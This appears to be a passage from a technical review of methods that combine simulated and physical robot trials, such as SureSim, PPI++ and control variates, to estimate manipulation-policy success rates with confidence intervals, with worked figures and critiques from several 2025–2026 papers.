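The SureSim team tested two policies on a Franka arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They made a 3D model of each object from a single photograph and added more than 2,100 models from the RoboCasa collection. One policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, using 200 demonstrations, and had to do the same with the other objects. The other was π0, fine-tuned to put seven kinds of object into a box. The team gave partial credit, such as half a point for a successful grasp.

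In each test they drew 60 pairs at random, repeated the draw 100 times and averaged the results:

| Test | Correlation over pairs | Variance of real scores | Variance of real minus simulated | Physical trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, three starting positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

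For the tomato policy, each of the 60 pairs was an object that the robot had tried from five positions, so the correction used 300 physical trials, not 60. Adding 700 simulated objects narrowed the 90% interval from 0.187 to 0.16, about 14%. Under the normal approximation, the variances in the table would allow a reduction of up to 28%, so much of the possible gain was given up to keep the interval valid for small samples.

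In the third test, the team left out the one starting position that was difficult for π0. The simulator had correctly shown that position to be harder, which evidently accounted for much of the correlation in the second test. The robot averaged 0.983 on the other three positions, leaving almost no variation to predict.

### The assumptions behind the guarantee

The guarantee holds only if the physical setups are drawn at random from the same population as the simulated ones, and that population must be the one the tester cares about. Trials at forty convenient positions in the middle of the table do not support a claim about the whole table. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges a similar problem with self-driving cars, whose recorded data overrepresent interesting or dangerous situations.

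SureSim's experiments meet this requirement only roughly. The physical objects were toys that the team had collected, while the additional simulated objects came from a library. In the second test, π0 averaged 0.820 in simulation on the paired toys and 0.772 on the library objects, so the method lowers the 0.825 measured on the real robot to about 0.78. This adjustment is right if the 120 toys are an easy sample of the objects in question, but wrong if the library objects are a different population. The team says that no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists, and treats the 120 toys as an approximation.

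The interval is valid even if the simulated copies are inaccurate, because the pairs measure the error the copies introduce. Poor copies only make the interval wider. But the tester has to make every copy the same way. The SureSim team measured the simulator's bias on models made from photographs and then removed it from results on library models, which may have a different bias.

Physical trials also have to be independent of one another, which is difficult when motors heat up. In *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026) switched their small arm off and on before every trial and let it cool for at least a minute.

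### Giving the simulator less weight

Plain prediction-powered inference trusts the simulated difference completely. *PPI++* (2023) adds a weight λ (unrelated to the gambler's stake):

estimate = robot average + λ × (average of the N simulated results − simulated average on the pairs)

Setting λ = 1 gives the plain method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the simulator. If simulated trials are plentiful, the best λ is Cov(Y, f) / Var(f). In the example, this is 0.74 with 6 disagreements and 0.26 with 14. The standard errors become 0.057 and 0.075, so even the simulator with 14 disagreements now helps slightly.

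*PPI++* describes the tuned estimate as never worse than using the real data alone. *No Free Lunch* (2025) disputes this for small samples, where the tester has to estimate the best weight from the same few pairs. For normally distributed results, the tuned estimate is better only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is about 0.16 with 40 pairs. This condition is still much easier to meet than the plain method's.

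Luo and colleagues had already used the same idea for cars under an older name, control variates. With the best weight, their estimate has variance

(1/n) × [1 − N/(N + n) × ρ²] × Var(Y)

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results over the pairs. Their simulator reconstructs scenes from recorded drives, so each real drive comes with a natural simulated partner. For 138 drives through intersections they compared the car's closest distance to another vehicle in both settings, and added 781 simulated drives. The correlation was 0.995, and the estimate was as precise as one from 807 real drives. Even a perfect simulator could not have matched more than 919, the total number of drives.

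The method barely helped with a four-legged robot that had to walk at a commanded speed. Over 200 pairs, the correlation was 0.07 and the variance fell by 0.3%. Luo and colleagues then trained a small model on 50 of the pairs to predict the real error from the simulated error and the commanded speed. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but the variance fell by only about 6%, equivalent to about 13 extra physical trials. The paper's claim of 38% more trials doesn't count the 50 pairs used for training.

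The SureSim team objects to the confidence intervals that Luo and colleagues compute with control variates. These intervals depend on a variance estimated from the pairs, and that estimate may be too low when the sample is small. The SureSim team tested the intervals by using one simulator setting as a stand-in for reality, so that they could measure the true average closely. The intervals contained that average less often as the team added simulated trials. A developer who wants a good single estimate can reasonably use a tuned weight, but someone who has to guarantee a minimum success rate needs the more conservative interval.

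### Successors in 2026

Mahboob and colleagues' method does not require paired trials. They collect forecasts from many simulators, some deliberately wrong, and weight each physical trial according to how far the running average is from the combined forecast. This usually beat plain averaging, including in tests of how accurately the small arm placed a bucket. But if all the trials come from the same population, there is no reason to expect one to be more informative than another. The gain therefore probably comes from keeping the average close to the forecast, which helps only if the forecast is good. In the arm tests, a set of simulators biased in one direction did not help.

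They also rebuilt SureSim from its description, because its code was not public, and tested it on a walking humanoid, using another simulator in place of the real world. With 30 pairs and 20 additional simulated trials, SureSim was less accurate than plain averaging. With 3,200 additional trials, it beat averaging and matched their own method. They acknowledge that SureSim's main strength is its intervals.

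*Beyond Binary Success* (2026), a framework for diagnosing fine manipulation, uses a variant of the original method that computes separate intervals for the correction and the simulated average and adds them. The SureSim team had found that this variant needs many more simulated trials to reach the same interval width. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) applies the correction during training, and pairs individual real and simulated actions by resetting the simulator to each recorded real state.

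SureSim picks its physical trials at random, though its developers suggested concentrating them where the simulator is least reliable. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) tests six ways of deciding which camera view, table height and object position to try next, within a budget of 100 physical trials.

All these methods estimate the performance of one policy. An unrelated paper on comparing policies, also titled *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), notes that methods combining simulated and physical trials do not address comparisons. A tester could apply the same formula to the difference in performance between two policies, but the simulator would then have to predict on which setups one policy beats the other.

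### Agreement on single trials

The experiments that support simulated rankings mostly compare average success rates across policies. SureSim has a stricter requirement, that the simulator be right about individual setups. Suppose a policy succeeds in 60% of trials both in simulation and on the physical robot, but its success in a simulated setup is independent of its success in the matching physical one. The simulator's average is exactly right, and if this holds for every policy, it also ranks them perfectly. But the two outcomes differ in 48% of pairs, and the plain correction doubles the variance compared with using the physical trials alone.

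The published counts in *SO-101 Bench*, whose simulator ranked its five policies correctly, allow a check on real data. If a tester had used the 45 pairs for each policy to correct an unlimited number of simulated trials, the estimate would have been as precise as this many physical trials:

| Policy | Pairs with the same outcome | Plain correction | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 76% | 50 | 56 |
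| Galaxea 0.5 | 64% | 33 | 49 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24 | 47 |
| π0.5 | 64% | 25 | 52 |
| MolmoAct2 | 91% | 73 | 105 |

The simulator's correct ranking of the five policies doesn't show how much its results help when combined with physical trials. For three of the policies, the plain correction would have been worse than leaving the simulator out. Even with the best weight, which a tester would have to estimate, the simulator adds the equivalent of only 2 to 11 physical trials for every policy except MolmoAct2.

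A simulated trial and its physical counterpart can disagree by chance as well as through simulator error. A robot can succeed once and fail the next time from what looks like the same setup, and the result of a single simulated run of the same policy also depends on chance. SureSim reduces this problem by averaging simulated results over nearby starting positions.

Simulated and physical outcomes can agree closely when conditions are favourable. *RESET* (2026) builds a simulated world from one demonstration and improves a control program there. After each physical trial, the team worked out the objects' actual positions from the first camera image, recreated them in the simulator and ran the same program. The outcomes matched in 95% of 80 trials on one robot and 90% on another. The 95% is less impressive than it looks, because the first robot succeeded in 91% of its trials, so a simulator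 in which every trial succeeded would have matched 91% of the time. The 90% is more informative, because the second robot succeeded in 76% of its trials. By the same calculation as before, the 80 trials would be worth at least 128 on the first robot and 145 on the second.

Because a ranking shows little about agreement on single trials, *When the World Is the Test Suite* recommends that reports state whether any paired physical trials exist and how many. A tester also needs such pairs to find out whether a simulator is suitable for this method. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, telling two correlations apart takes several hundred pairs, so someone choosing between two simulators could use more physical trials to make the choice than SureSim would save in a single test.
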